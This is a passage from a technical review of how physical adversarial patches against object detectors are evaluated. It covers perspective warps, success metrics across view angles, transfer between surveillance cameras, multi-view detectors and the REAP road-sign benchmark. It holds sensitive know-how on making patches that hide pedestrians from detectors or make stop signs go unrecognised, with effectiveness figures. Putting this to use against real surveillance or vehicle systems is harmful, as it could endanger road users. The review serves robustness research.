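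Moving the corners at random also gives a poor sample of the views that matter. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Liang, Cao and Xiao, 2026) uses perspective warps to help attacks transfer between models rather than to simulate a camera. In its main setting, each corner can move by up to 30% of the image's width and height. If a tester used that setting and moved all four corners independently, the top and bottom edges would both shrink to half their width or less in only about one draw in 5,000, whereas a patch seen at 60° from an unchanged distance is always narrowed that much. The test would therefore contain many odd quadrilaterals but almost no strongly foreshortened views.

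If the tester instead samples the camera's rotation and distance, each picture has a known view angle in degrees. The tester can then plot success against angle and later take a photograph from the same position. The tester can also limit the samples to positions that a car would pass through on its way to a sign. This method requires a realistic focal length and patch size, because they determine how strongly the edges converge and how many pixels the patch covers.

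### Perspective inside an attack on road signs

In *Natural AE*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2020) used EOT with a perspective warp to make altered stop signs that fool object detectors. At each optimisation step, they resized and blurred the sign to imitate distance, warped it to imitate a new angle, varied the brightness and contrast, added noise, and pasted the result onto a random photograph. The blur increases as the sign gets smaller, which roughly imitates the loss of detail when a camera is far away. Because the blur comes after the resizing, it cannot remove false patterns that the resizing created.

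They tested the finished signs by photographing each print from 45 positions indoors and 45 outdoors, at distances of 1 to 5 m. The angles run from 30° to 150°, apparently with 90° as head-on, so the most oblique views are 60° to either side. An attack succeeded if the detector missed the sign or called it something else. The success rate counts only positions from which the detector recognised an unaltered sign.

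| Altered sign | Detector | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Faster R-CNN | 73% | 60% |
| Second | Faster R-CNN | 58% | 80% |
| Third | YOLO v2 | 71% | 82% |

The detectors recognised the unaltered sign from all 45 positions in both settings, so its failure rate was zero and these success rates equal the attack gains. Each position accounts for 2.2 percentage points. The second sign's success rate was 22 points higher outdoors, which Xue and colleagues attribute to dim indoor light that kept the camera from capturing its faint alterations. Each rate combines all angles and distances, so a sign that failed at 60° could have the same score as one that failed at 5 m.

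It is unclear how much the perspective warp contributed. The team also made signs with only one kind of simulated change each, including one with the warp alone, and presented photographs in which these signs fooled a detector. The photographs show a few successes, but measuring the warp's benefit would require comparing success rates for two signs made in the same way, except that only one was optimised with the warp.

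### Measuring success against pose

Lennon and colleagues varied the range of poses used to make a patch separately from the range used to test it, whereas Athalye's experiment used the same range for both. They sampled rotations and distances, computed the perspective warp for each, and pasted the warped patch into ImageNet photographs. The attacker had full access to the model, an ImageNet classifier called ResNet-50.

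Preliminary trials had shown that some target labels are much easier to attack than others, so the team chose 15 labels, five each from those with high, medium and low success. They optimised each patch on 200 batches of 32 images and tested it on 320 images at every test pose. Their score, mean Attack Success over Transformations (mAST), is

$$\text{mAST} = \frac{\bar{S}_1 + \dots + \bar{S}_n}{n}, \qquad \bar{S}_k = \frac{1}{b - a} \int_a^b S_k(\phi)\, d\phi$$

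Here $\phi$ is the pose parameter under test, $a$ and $b$ are the ends of its range, and $S_k(\phi)$ is the success rate at $\phi$ for the $k$-th of $n$ target labels. The integral averages over poses, and the fraction on the left then averages over labels. A score of 1 means the attack always works.

The team tested yaw, roll and distance. Yaw turns the patch about its vertical axis, and it equals the view angle when the patch is in the middle of the picture. Roll spins the patch within its own plane. Distance is in arbitrary units, and the team kept it at 7 while testing yaw and roll. They tested yaw over 180° in steps of 3°.

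| Parameter | Range used to make the patch | Easy labels | Medium labels | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yaw | 0° only | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Yaw | ±20° | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Yaw | ±40° | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Yaw | ±60° | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Roll | 0° only | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Roll | ±45° | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Roll | ±90° | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Roll | ±180° | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
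| Distance | 7 only | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Distance | 6 to 8 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Distance | 5 to 9 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Distance | 4 to 10 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.20 |

Wider patch ranges usually helped. Lennon's team report gains in all their experiments, though the table has small exceptions, such as a fall from 0.09 to 0.07 for hard labels under yaw. The choice of label mattered even more. No patch range brought the hard labels above 0.20, so the result of a test on a single label depends heavily on which label is chosen.

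For yaw, success dropped steeply at about 60° and was zero by 70° in almost every case. Lennon and colleagues attribute this to foreshortening, which reduces a patch's apparent width to half at 60° and a third at 70°, and they call the cutoff fundamental. The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because the widest range of yaw angles used to make a patch ended at 60°, where the decline begins, and the yaw tests used a single distance. A larger or nearer patch would still cover many pixels at 70° and might work there.

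The cutoff also limits the score. If a patch fails everywhere beyond 70°, 40 of the 180 degrees count as zero, so the highest possible score is 0.78. The best yaw result, 0.52, corresponds to an average success rate of about 67% within ±70°.

Roll causes no foreshortening, and the patches could be made to tolerate it completely. Easy and medium patches made without any roll succeeded almost every time when upright but failed as soon as they were tilted. Medium patches made with every rotation included worked between 40% and 80% of the time at all rotations, so their peak success rate was lower but their performance was more consistent.

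When Lennon's team varied yaw and roll together on a grid, each had much the same effect as it had alone, so a tester may be able to measure them one at a time. This may not work for yaw and distance, because both reduce the number of pixels the patch covers. The team did not vary those two together.

### Which angles count, and for how much

mAST gives every angle in the test range the same weight. *AngleRoCL* uses a more general formula, the angle-aware attack success rate:

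$$\text{AASR} = \int_\Omega w(\theta)\, \text{ASR}(\theta)\, d\theta \times 100\%$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of angles under test and the weights $w(\theta)$ integrate to 1. A tester who has a particular camera in mind can give more weight to the angles at which that camera will see the patch.

The range of angles alone can change the average score substantially. *AngleRoCL* simulates angles over ±90° in steps of 1°, but photographs its prints over ±70° in steps of 10°. For a patch that never works beyond 70°, the average is 22% lower over the wider range, even if the patch behaves identically in both tests. The simulated and photographed averages are therefore not directly comparable.

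The score also depends on how the viewpoints are weighted, and no weighting is neutral. If a tester spaces view angles evenly between 0° and 90°, a third of them lie beyond 60°. If the tester instead spaces camera positions evenly over a hemisphere in front of the patch, half of them lie beyond 60°, because each degree of view angle covers more area near the hemisphere's rim. A patch that always works up to 60° and never beyond scores 67% in the first test and 50% in the second.

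A moving car produces another mix of view angles. Suppose it drives at constant speed towards a sign that stands 3 m to the side of its path and faces straight down the road. If the camera records from 50 m away until 5 m, the view angle stays below 10° for nearly three-quarters of that time and reaches only 31° at the end. The small angles also come from the longest distances, where the sign covers the fewest pixels. An average over angles at one fixed distance can't represent this drive, whatever weights the tester chooses.

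### Average, worst case and control

Very different patches can have the same average score, even when the range of angles and their weights are fixed. A patch that always works up to 47° and never beyond scores 0.52 over ±90°, and so does one that works 52% of the time at every angle. Against a fixed camera at 30°, the first always succeeds, while the second succeeds about half the time.

Reporting the worst angle as well would separate them, but the tester first has to set a sensible limit on the range of angles. Over the full ±90°, the worst-angle score is zero for every flat patch, because the pattern vanishes when seen edge-on. The score is also sensitive to chance. If a patch's true success rate is 50% at each of 15 angles and the tester takes 20 pictures per angle, the lowest observed rate will typically be around 30%. Lennon and colleagues considered only average performance and left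 the worst case to future work.

Every score also needs a control, because models fail in difficult views even without an attack. In physical tests with a cut-out figure of a person, *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* found that detection became less reliable with distance when the figure had no patch or a random one. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* compares its patches with clean images and with a patch of random noise. Images without a patch give the model's ordinary failure rate, and a noise patch of the same size also accounts for the effect of covering part of the person.

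An invented test of two patches meant to hide people from a detector shows how these choices interact. The first four rows give the percentage of people the detector misses, and the attack gain is the percentage missed with a patch minus the percentage missed without one.

| View angle | 0° | 20° | 40° | 60° | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 4 | 8 | 20 | 60 | 23 |
| Noise patch | 8 | 12 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
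| Patch A | 92 | 84 | 48 | 72 | 74 |
| Patch B | 68 | 68 | 64 | 76 | 69 |
| Attack gain of A (points) | 88 | 76 | 28 | 12 | 51 |
| Attack gain of B (points) | 64 | 60 | 44 | 16 | 46 |

Patch A has the higher average in both raw success and attack gain. Patch B scores higher if the tester looks only at the worst angle. Patch B also has the higher average gain, 36 points against 32, for a camera that takes 40% of its pictures at 40°, 40% at 60° and 10% at each of the other angles.

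Without the control, the tester would also misjudge where the patches fail. In raw success, both patches are weakest at 40° and seem to recover at 60°, but their gains do not recover, because the detector misses most people at 60° anyway. A adds 12 points at that angle, but little of this comes from its pattern, since a patch of plain noise adds 10.

The control matters less when the attack aims at one specific wrong label, since a model rarely returns that label by accident. In Athalye's tests, the classifier gave the randomly transformed original images the target label only 0.01% of the time, so subtracting the control barely changes the 96.4% success rate. If any wrong label had counted, the success rate would have been 99.1%, but the classifier already mislabelled 30% of the transformed originals, so the gain would have been about 69 points.

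*AdvScene* sorts views into bins by distance and angle instead of reporting a single average. For each bin, it reports the success rate, plus the attack gain for attacks that aim to cause any wrong label or hide an object. Someone who knows where a camera will be can look up the relevant bins, or weight them to match the camera's route. Each bin needs enough pictures to give a reliable success rate. With 20 pictures, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

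## Does an attack made for one camera carry over to the others?

Public spaces often have several surveillance cameras that see the same pedestrian from different viewpoints. In 2021, Tarchoun and colleagues used perspective warps to measure how well a patch that hides a person from a detector on one camera works on the others. They made the patch with the method from *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, which adjusts the pixels to lower the detector's objectness score (its confidence that a box contains an object). The method also penalises colours that printers can't reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

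The team put the finished patch on the people in one camera's pictures, which served as the reference view. They used at least four matching points to compute the warp from that view to each of the others. They then transferred the patch and ran the results through YOLOv2, the detector that the patch method was designed to attack.

### Seven cameras and one crowd

Their first test used Wildtrack, a public dataset of a dense crowd filmed by seven cameras with overlapping views. They put one patch on the front and one on the back of each visible person, so they split the cameras into two groups. They optimised the pattern on view 1, which was also the reference for views 4, 6 and 7. View 5, from the opposite side, was the reference for views 2 and 3. Recall covers only people visible in both views.

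| View | Recall without patch | Recall with patch | Relative loss | Attack gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference) | 17.4% | 1.0% | 94% | 16 points |
| 4 | 30.3% | 15.9% | 48% | 14 points |
| 6 | 7.6% | 4.0% | 47% | 4 points |
| 7 | 44.2% | 7.0% | 84% | 37 points |
| 5 (reference) | 43.4% | 9.7% | 78% | 34 points |
| 2 | 23.0% | 20.9% | 9% | 2 points |
| 3 | 24.6% | 10.3% | 58% | 14 points |

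Tarchoun's team use the relative loss, which is the attack gain divided by the recall without the patch, and conclude that the warped patch lost up to half its effectiveness on Wildtrack. That fits views 4 and 6, where the relative loss is about half that in view 1. But the relative loss is 9% in view 2, compared with 78% in view 5, a drop of nearly nine-tenths.

The views rank differently by attack gain. The patch removed 37 points of recall in view 7, more than in either reference view. In view 1 it could have removed at most 17 points, because YOLOv2 found only 17% of the people there to begin with. Whether the patch was weaker in view 7 than in view 1 therefore depends on the measure, but the collapse in view 2 is clear on both measures.

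YOLOv2's low recall is a problem for the whole test, because the detector missed between 56% and 92% of people who wore no patch. Detectors designed for several cameras do far better on the same crowd. *Multiview Detection with Shadow Transformer (and View-Coherent Data Augmentation)* (2021) reports a multi-object detection accuracy (MODA) of 91.5% for its detector, MVDeTr. MODA starts at 100% and falls with every missed person and every false detection. *MVDGC* (2026) lists the same detector's recall as 94.0%.

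The comparison isn't quite fair to YOLOv2, which had to find people in one picture at a time, even when others in the crowd hid them from that camera. MVDeTr could use all seven pictures. Still, the people YOLOv2 did find were probably the nearest and least hidden, and the relative losses apply only to them. The paper doesn't give the number of people used to calculate each percentage, so readers can't calculate the uncertainty.

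Some of the measured loss may come from the warp itself. The paper describes it as a transformation between whole frames. If the team used one matrix for each pair of cameras, that matrix could be exact for only one plane, while the pedestrians stood all over the scene and faced different ways. Some patches would then have landed partly off their wearers, and the measured effect of view angle would include the effect of this misplacement.

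The paper also appears to swap the names of two parts of the matrix, calling $p_{31}$ and $p_{32}$ the translation and $p_{13}$ and $p_{23}$ the tilt. When it writes the warp as fractions, it leaves the 1 out of the denominator. The matrix is correct, so these are probably mistakes in the write-up and not in the experiment.

### A test that isolates the angle

Wildtrack's cameras differ in distance, lighting and crowding as well as in angle. To isolate the effect of angle, Tarchoun's team photographed 18 people, 11 indoors and seven outdoors, from seven angles and two distances. They called the 252 photographs LATIS-MVAPE. For each change of view, they marked 18 pairs of matching points by hand.

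They made two patches from this set, one using only the head-on photographs and the other also using the photographs from 30° to one side. In the paper, head-on is 90°, so its 60° view is the −30° row here.

| View angle | Recall without patch | Recall with head-on patch | Recall with two-view patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| −85° | 100% | 71% | 65% |
| −60° | 100% | 75% | 72% |
| −30° | 100% | 92% | 100% |
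| 0° (reference) | 100% | 39% | 28% |
| 30° | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| 60° | 100% | 93% | 82% |
| 85° | 100% | 83% | 83% |

YOLOv2 detected everyone who wore no patch, so every miss counts towards the attack gain. The head-on patch gained 61 points from the front but only 7 or 8 points at 30° to either side. Foreshortening alone would suggest a much smaller drop, since a surface at 30° still appears 87% as wide.

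With 18 people and two distances, there are at most 36 photographs per angle. The exact totals aren't in the paper, but the percentages fit totals of between 28 and 36. For 36 photographs, a recall of 39% has a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 55%, and a recall of 92% has one of about 78% to 97%. The difference between head-on and 30° is much too large to be due to chance. Many of the smaller differences could be, especially because the two photographs of each person at an angle are not independent.

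The paper mentions no separate test photographs, so the head-on patch may have done well from the front partly because the team optimised it on the photographs used to test it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the team also optimised the two-view patch on the −30° photographs, and it hid nobody in them.

That failure is odd, because the −30° view had been added to the training. Recall at that angle was still 100%, slightly above the 92% for the head-on patch. The difference is only three photographs, so the extra training probably didn't make the patch worse, but nothing suggests that it helped. Tarchoun and colleagues nevertheless recommend adding warps or pictures from several views to the training. The pose experiments by Lennon and colleagues support that advice much better than this result does.

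The side views are even harder to explain, because both patches seem to work better as the person turns beyond 30°. Averaged over both sides, recall with the head-on patch fell from 92% at 30° to 84% at 60° and 77% at 85°. With the two-view patch, it fell from 98% to 77% and then 74%. A patch should be nearly useless at 85°, where a flat one on the chest would keep about 9% of its width, and on a real person the arm and the curve of the body would hide much of that. Chance could account for part of the drop in recall, but with more than 60 photographs at each angle, the two-view patch's 24-point drop between 30° and 85° is hard to dismiss.

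A likely explanation is that the warp left the patch too wide, though this is only an inference. A person is not flat, so no single warp can match all 18 points exactly. If many of the points lay on the head, shoulders and legs, the best-fitting warp could have spread a chest patch across the person's side, where no camera would have seen it. A patch that wide could also have caused misses just by covering the body. The team had no plain-noise control patch to measure that effect and did not photograph any printed patches.

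### How quickly do patches fail with angle?

Later physical tests confirm that angle matters, but their results differ on how much. The closest comparison is in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, which used patches based on the same method against the same detector. The team showed each patch on a flat screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs and filmed from up to 45° on either side. The results only roughly matched the team's expectation that the attack would be strongest head-on and weaken steadily towards the sides, and some patches still worked at the most oblique angles.

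These patches had an easier test in one respect because cardboard people are flat. Their training also used varied photographs with random rotations, sizes and brightness, whereas Tarchoun's patches came from a small set of photographs. Either difference could help explain why Tarchoun's head-on patch lost nearly all its effect by 30°.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested detectors that had defences against patches, using photographs of 30 kinds of printed patch taken over a range of ±90°. The attacks were strongest from the front. Average precision, which falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones, was 30–50% lower within about 30° of head-on than at other angles. There were 540 frames, or 18 per patch, spread over several distances, angles and light levels, so they are weak evidence about any individual patch.

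*PapMOT* (2025) reports a stricter limit. Its patches attack trackers, which follow pedestrians from frame to frame, and they generally worked only within 15° of facing the camera. The paper suggests adding rotation to the training. Whether the limit is 15°, 30° or 45° seems to depend on the patch, training method and task, so a tester can't assume that one attack's limit applies to another.

### When one patch has to fool every camera

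Tarchoun and colleagues suggest combining cameras as a defence, because a patch would then have to work in every view, including the one where it is weakest.

For separate detectors, the weakest view is really an upper limit, and the patch can do much worse. Suppose there are $n$ cameras and the patch fools camera $i$ with probability $p_i$. The probability $P_{\text{all}}$ that it fools all of them at once must satisfy

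$$\max\Big(0,\; p_1 + \dots + p_n - (n-1)\Big) \;\le\; P_{\text{all}} \;\le\; \min(p_1, \dots, p_n)$$

Where it falls between these limits depends on whether the patch fails at the same moments for every camera. For a patch that fools each camera 60% of the time, the range is wide:

| Number of cameras | Failures overlap as little as possible | Failures independent | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
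| 2 | 20% | 36% | 60% |
| 3 | 0% | 22% | 60% |
| 7 | 0% | 3% | 60% |

A shared cause, such as dim light or a badly printed patch, tends to make an attack fail on several cameras at once. Viewpoint often has the opposite effect, since a person who turns the patch towards one camera may be turning it away from another. If a flat patch stops working at a view angle of about 70°, as most of those tested by Lennon and colleagues did, it can't fool two cameras at once when their lines of sight to it are more than 140° apart. With *PapMOT*'s limit of 15°, it can't fool both when they are more than 30° apart.

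The rate at which all the cameras miss a person with a patch also needs to be compared with the rate for people without one. If the Wildtrack recalls for views 1, 4, 6 and 7 applied to the same people and the misses were independent, all four cameras would miss a person with a patch 74% of the time and a person without one 30% of the time. How often the cameras actually miss the same person is unknown because the paper reports each view separately.

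Răduţoiu and colleagues measured joint success with the row of three webcams described earlier. On a monitor, they displayed patches designed to make YOLOv3 detect a person, car, traffic light or stop sign that wasn't there. A camera counted as fooled if its detector gave the intended label with a score above 50%.

They compared three ways of making the patches:

- ShapeShifter, an earlier method, uses Expectation over Transformation with affine warps, so its training includes no perspective.
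- Transcender, their own method, places the patch on a three-dimensional object and renders it from random camera positions up to 35° to either side.
- Transcender-MC renders each scene from three side-by-side positions and optimises the patch for all of them together.

Every patch counted once at each of three distances, which makes 2,688 trials for Transcender-MC. Its patches fooled all three cameras in 33% of trials and at least one camera in 71%. For ShapeShifter, the figures were 22% and 51%. Transcender fooled all three in 26% of trials, so optimising for three cameras together seems to have contributed more than rendering did. (One passage of the paper gives Transcender 22% and 51%, but those are ShapeShifter's figures.)

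The cameras were fairly close together in angle. According to the description of the set-up, the screen was 100, 150 or 200 cm away and neighbouring cameras were 70 cm apart, so the outer cameras were at view angles of 35°, 25° and 19°, all within the range used to train Transcender-MC. A caption gives the distances as 50, 100 and 150 cm instead, which would raise the largest angle to 54°.

At first sight, the cameras were fooled together far more often than chance would predict. If each camera had been fooled equally often and independently, a 71% chance of fooling at least one would imply a 34% chance for each camera and only a 4% chance for all three. The observed rate for all three was 33%, about eight times as high.

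But different patches succeeded at very different rates, and pooling their results can produce the same pattern. ShapeShifter's person patches fooled all three cameras in 48% of trials and its car patches in 37%, while its traffic lights and stop signs essentially never did. Suppose the person patches fooled each camera independently 78% of the time, the car patches did so 72% of the time, and the others never worked. The patches would then fool all three cameras in 21% of trials overall and at least one in 49%, very close to the observed 22% and 51%. The pooled results therefore can't show whether a particular patch tends to fail on all three cameras together. Răduţoiu's team would have to report joint success for each patch over repeated trials to show that.

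Whether extra cameras help defend against an attack also depends on the attack's goal. If a system reports an object whenever any camera detects it, an attacker must fool every camera to hide a person but only one to create a false stop sign. Under that rule, Transcender-MC's success rate would be 71%, and adding cameras would give the attacker more chances to create a false sign. Requiring all three cameras to agree would lower the rate to 33%, but an attacker could then hide a person by fooling just one camera.

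Răduţoiu and colleagues also rendered the patches on a turned billboard, road sign and T-shirt and displayed the images on the monitor. ShapeShifter's person patches fooled all three cameras in 48% of trials when shown directly, but in only 3% on the billboard. Transcender-MC's person patches fooled all three in 22% of trials on the billboard, 40% on the sign and 15% on the T-shirt. The team attribute ShapeShifter's drop on the billboard to rotation, since a flat billboard doesn't deform the patch. The patch probably also covered less of the screen, and Transcender-MC had the advantage of training on some of the same objects. Because the cameras were viewing a flat picture, all three saw the same side of the T-shirt, which they wouldn't with a real one.

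An attacker can avoid the limits of a single flat patch by covering a whole outfit with the pattern. In physical tests of patterned clothing, *AdvTiles* (2026) reports success rates above 90% from most angles around the wearer. It measures each angle separately, but with rates this high, it matters less how much the successes at different angles overlap. If the attack fools each of three cameras at least 90% of the time, it must fool all three at once at least 70% of the time. For seven cameras, that minimum drops to 30%.

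Most recent tests still score one view at a time. For example, *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports the success rate for each camera position in a driving simulator, averaged over several detectors. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026), a survey, divides testing into five stages, one of which covers changes in distance and camera. It finds that most papers complete only the early stages.

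### Detectors that merge the views

The calculation above assumes that each camera has its own detector, but the systems that Tarchoun's team had in mind combine the cameras' views before detecting people. According to *Enhanced Multi-View Pedestrian Detection Using Probabilistic Occupancy Volume* (2025), one of these systems, MVDet, extracts features from each camera's picture, uses a perspective warp to project them onto a shared map of the ground, and looks for people on that map. The warp is exact only for the ground, so the features of a standing person stretch across the map like a shadow. MVDeTr adds a transformer, a network that learns which points in the different views to combine, partly to cope with this distortion.

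Răduţoiu and colleagues report that, in a 2022 study by members of Tarchoun's group, patches made for a single-view detector did poorly against a multi-view one and had even less effect when they appeared in fewer views. In *Fool the Hydra*, Tarchoun (2023) also found that the multi-view detectors MVDet and MVDeTr held up fairly well against existing patches, even when everyone wore them in every view.

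Attacks designed for the merged detectors were much more effective. The attack on MVDet calculates how each view's patch affects the combined result and uses all the views to update the pattern, which reduced MODA by 73% of its original value. The attack on MVDeTr also disrupts the network's attention, the mechanism that selects which points to combine, and reduced MODA by 62%. If MODA started at the 91.5% reported in the original MVDeTr paper, a 62% loss would leave about 35%.

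Those results weaken the case for merging views as a defence, but they don't show that a person could carry out the attack, because all the tests were digital. The attack on MVDeTr also put one patch in each camera's picture instead of one on each person, so the patches did not have to look like a single printed object seen from several sides.

The same limitation applies to the attacks in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, described earlier, which targeted MVDeTr on the seven views of Wildtrack. One version used one 46-pixel square per attacked view, and another used two 32-pixel squares. Given the image size, the reported 0.1% of total view area corresponds to about three attacked cameras.

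In the two-patch version, one patch draws the network's attention to the other, which contains the pattern that causes the error. The attack also worked when the two patches appeared in different cameras' pictures, with one kind in four views and the other in the remaining three. The researchers suggest that a real version would need both a printed T-shirt and a stationary patch, such as one on a bag or tent, but they did not build it.

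Research on self-driving cars has come closer to making patches consistent across cameras. *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (2023) describes patches fixed in three-dimensional space on objects that two of a car's cameras could both see, so each patch had the right shape in each picture. Bird's-eye-view models, which merge the cameras' pictures into a map seen from above, matched or beat other detectors on unaltered pictures where the cameras' views overlapped, but did worse under attack. The attacker had full access to the model and made new patches for every frame, which would be impossible with printed patches.

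*SABER* (2025) interprets the earlier evidence differently, concluding that bird's-eye-view models and the use of several frames generally improved robustness to pixel changes and flat patches. The question remains open, and the answer may depend on how freely the attacker can alter each picture. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) optimises a vehicle's surface, rather than a flat patch, across several rendered views and attacks the merged features directly.

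Using several frames can protect a system even when the patch is in view of all its cameras. *AdvMTO* (2026) notes that a detector with a memory may retain evidence of an object from earlier frames after the attack has disrupted the current one. A car that clearly detected a pedestrian from the side a moment ago may therefore still detect that person when the patch comes into full view.

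## How accurately can a warp place a patch in a real street photograph?

In Tarchoun's Wildtrack test, the effect of a badly placed patch could have been mistaken for an effect of viewpoint. Patches are easier to place correctly on road signs, because signs are flat and a sign's outline in a photograph shows the angle it was photographed from. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) used such outlines to build a benchmark of 14,651 signs in 8,433 street photographs. The photographs come from Mapillary Vistas, a public collection of street scenes from around the world in which annotators had already marked each sign's pixels.

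The benchmark stores a warp for every sign, along with two numbers that adjust a patch's brightness and contrast. A tester can use them to paste any digital patch onto thousands of real signs, and a full run takes about five hours on one graphics card. The team wanted an alternative to physical tests, which are usually too small for statistics, and to digital tests that paste a patch at a random position and ignore the sign's pose and lighting. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) expanded the benchmark to 100 kinds of sign and named the original version, which sorts signs into 11 classes by shape and size, REAP-S.

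### From an outline to a warp

A perspective warp needs four matching points. The software looks for them in the outline alone:

1. Trace the edge of the marked region.
2. Take its convex hull, the shape of a rubber band stretched around it. This fills in dents left by careless annotation or by an object in front of the sign.
3. Fit an ellipse. If the fit is poor, fit a polygon instead.
4. Compare the resulting shape with the prediction of a separate sign classifier, and flag any mismatch for a person to inspect.

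For a polygonal sign, the software matches the corners to those in a standard drawing and uses four of them. For a circular sign, it uses the ends of the ellipse's long and short axes. The team then checked the annotations by eye and corrected mistakes.

A triangular sign has only three corners, which give six equations. That is enough to solve for the six unknowns in an affine warp but not the eight in a perspective warp, so triangular signs get an affine warp. Three corners would narrow the sign's pose to a few candidates if the camera's focal length and the sign's true size were known, but the team had neither.

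Circular signs effectively get an affine warp too, although they have four keypoints. The ends of an ellipse's axes always form a parallelogram, and a warp from a square to a parallelogram is affine by Heckbert's corner test. Circles and triangles make up 64% of the signs in REAP-S, so most of the benchmark's warps have no perspective convergence, except where someone moved a keypoint by hand.

This reduces accuracy only slightly at ordinary distances. If a sign 75 cm wide is seen at 30° from 15 m and is 50 pixels tall in the photograph, each corner is off by about a third of a pixel.

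A circle's outline also doesn't show how far the sign has rotated within its own plane, because a circle looks the same after any such rotation. If the software treats the ellipse's axes as the sign's vertical and horizontal, it will tilt the patch whenever the camera is both below the sign and to one side. Lennon's roll tests showed that tilt can matter, though the manual check may have caught the worst cases.

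The size of the patch is a larger source of error. REAP-S specifies patches in inches, which is sensible because an attacker prints a sticker of a fixed size, but drawing the patch to scale then requires the sign's real size. Hingun and colleagues assign each class one standard size from US guidelines for expressways, although the photographs come from many countries and signs of the same class vary in size. A US stop sign can be 24, 30, 36 or 48 inches wide, and REAP-S assumes 36. On a 24-inch sign, a 10-inch patch should span 42% of the width, but the benchmark draws it across only 28%. If that sign is 50 pixels wide in the photograph, each edge of the patch is about 3.5 pixels out of place, roughly ten times the error from the affine warp in the previous example.

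### Comparing rendered corners with real ones

To check the rendering, the team photographed 11 real signs, one from each class, in four scenes with different lighting. They took each picture with and without a printed patch, which gave 44 pairs. They rendered the patch onto the picture of the bare sign and measured how far the rendered patch's corners were from those of the real patch.

The average corner error was 1.72 when the software only moved and scaled the patch, 1.35 with an affine warp and 1.13 with a perspective warp. The error with the perspective warp was 34% lower than with moving and scaling, but only 16% lower than with the affine warp. The standard errors for the two warps are about 0.06 and 0.07, so the perspective warp is probably more accurate than the affine warp, although the 44 pairs show only 11 different signs and are not independent.

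The results table gives no unit for these errors. The appendix describes the measure as the "(square) Euclidean distance" between matching corners in two-dimensional coordinates, so the unit is probably pixels. The errors are still hard to interpret without knowing the patches' size. A one-pixel error hardly matters on a patch 100 pixels wide, but it is a tenth of the width of a 10-pixel patch.

Hingun and colleagues also marked the signs' keypoints by hand for this test, so the result measures how well a warp places a patch when the corners have been found carefully. It excludes any error from the automatic outline procedure. They did not report view angles, so the test can't show how the corner error grows as the camera moves to the side. Nor did they report whether a detector responded the same way to the real and rendered patches.

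They measured colour separately, using the real patch's own corners so that misplacement would not affect the result. The best method had an average error of 0.11 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), or about 28 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. That method treats lighting as a change in contrast and brightness:

$$P_{\text{relit}} = \alpha P + \beta$$

Here $P$ is the patch's pixel values, $\beta$ is the 20th percentile of the real sign's pixel values, and $\alpha$ is the difference between their 80th and 20th percentiles. If the 20th percentile is 0.15 and the 80th is 0.55, black in the patch becomes 0.15 and white becomes 0.55, so the patch keeps 40% of its contrast. The software adjusts the colours first, then warps the patch and blends it into the photograph.

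Using percentiles instead of the darkest and brightest pixels keeps a few stray pixels from distorting the correction, but it also makes the correction depend on the sign's design. If black lettering covers less than a fifth of a white sign, both percentiles fall among the white pixels. The formula then gives the patch almost no contrast, whereas a real sticker in the same light would keep much more.

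### Real signs and synthetic ones

Hingun's team compared REAP-S with a simpler test typical of earlier work. In that test, they pasted one standard drawing of each class of sign onto random street backgrounds and rotated it by up to 15°. For each test, they optimised a separate patch for each class and detector, with full access to the detector. They made the REAP-S patches using 50 images per class, which they kept out of the test set.

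An attack counted as a success if a detector that recognised the bare sign missed the patched one or gave it the wrong class. The team adjusted the detectors' confidence thresholds so that they missed about the same share of bare signs in both tests. Faster R-CNN missed 19.8% of bare synthetic signs and 20.2% of those in REAP-S, so misses on bare signs can't explain the gap in attack success.

| Detector and patch size | Success on synthetic signs | Success on REAP-S |
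|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, 10 × 10 inches | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| YOLOF, 10 × 10 inches | 88.6% | 38.9% |
| DINO, 10 × 10 inches | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, two of 10 × 20 inches | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF, two of 10 × 20 inches | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| DINO, two of 10 × 20 inches | 96.4% | 83.5% |

The synthetic test overstated the small patch's success rate by 29 to 50 percentage points. It also made a defence look much less effective. Against a Faster R-CNN that the team trained on patched images to resist such attacks, the small patch succeeded 43.9% of the time on synthetic signs and 5.1% of the time on REAP-S.

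The team conclude that patches threaten road signs less than earlier work suggested. That holds for the 10-inch patch, but the larger pair still succeeded on more than four-fifths of real signs. One passage in the paper also understates the small patch's effect, giving the rise in missed signs on REAP-S as 8 to 12 points. The paper's table shows a rise of 23 to 32 points for the three undefended detectors.

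Hingun and colleagues further argue that synthetic results don't predict which classes of sign are vulnerable. Their results for Faster R-CNN and the small patch appear below, next to the share of the sign that the patch would cover, worked out from the assumed sign sizes:

| Class | Share covered | Synthetic | REAP-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small diamond | 18% | 99.9% | 89.1% |
| Square | 18% | 100.0% | 80.1% |
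| Triangle | 18% | 99.5% | 65.7% |
| Small rectangle | 23% | 100.0% | 62.0% |
| Medium rectangle | 9% | 50.8% | 34.0% |
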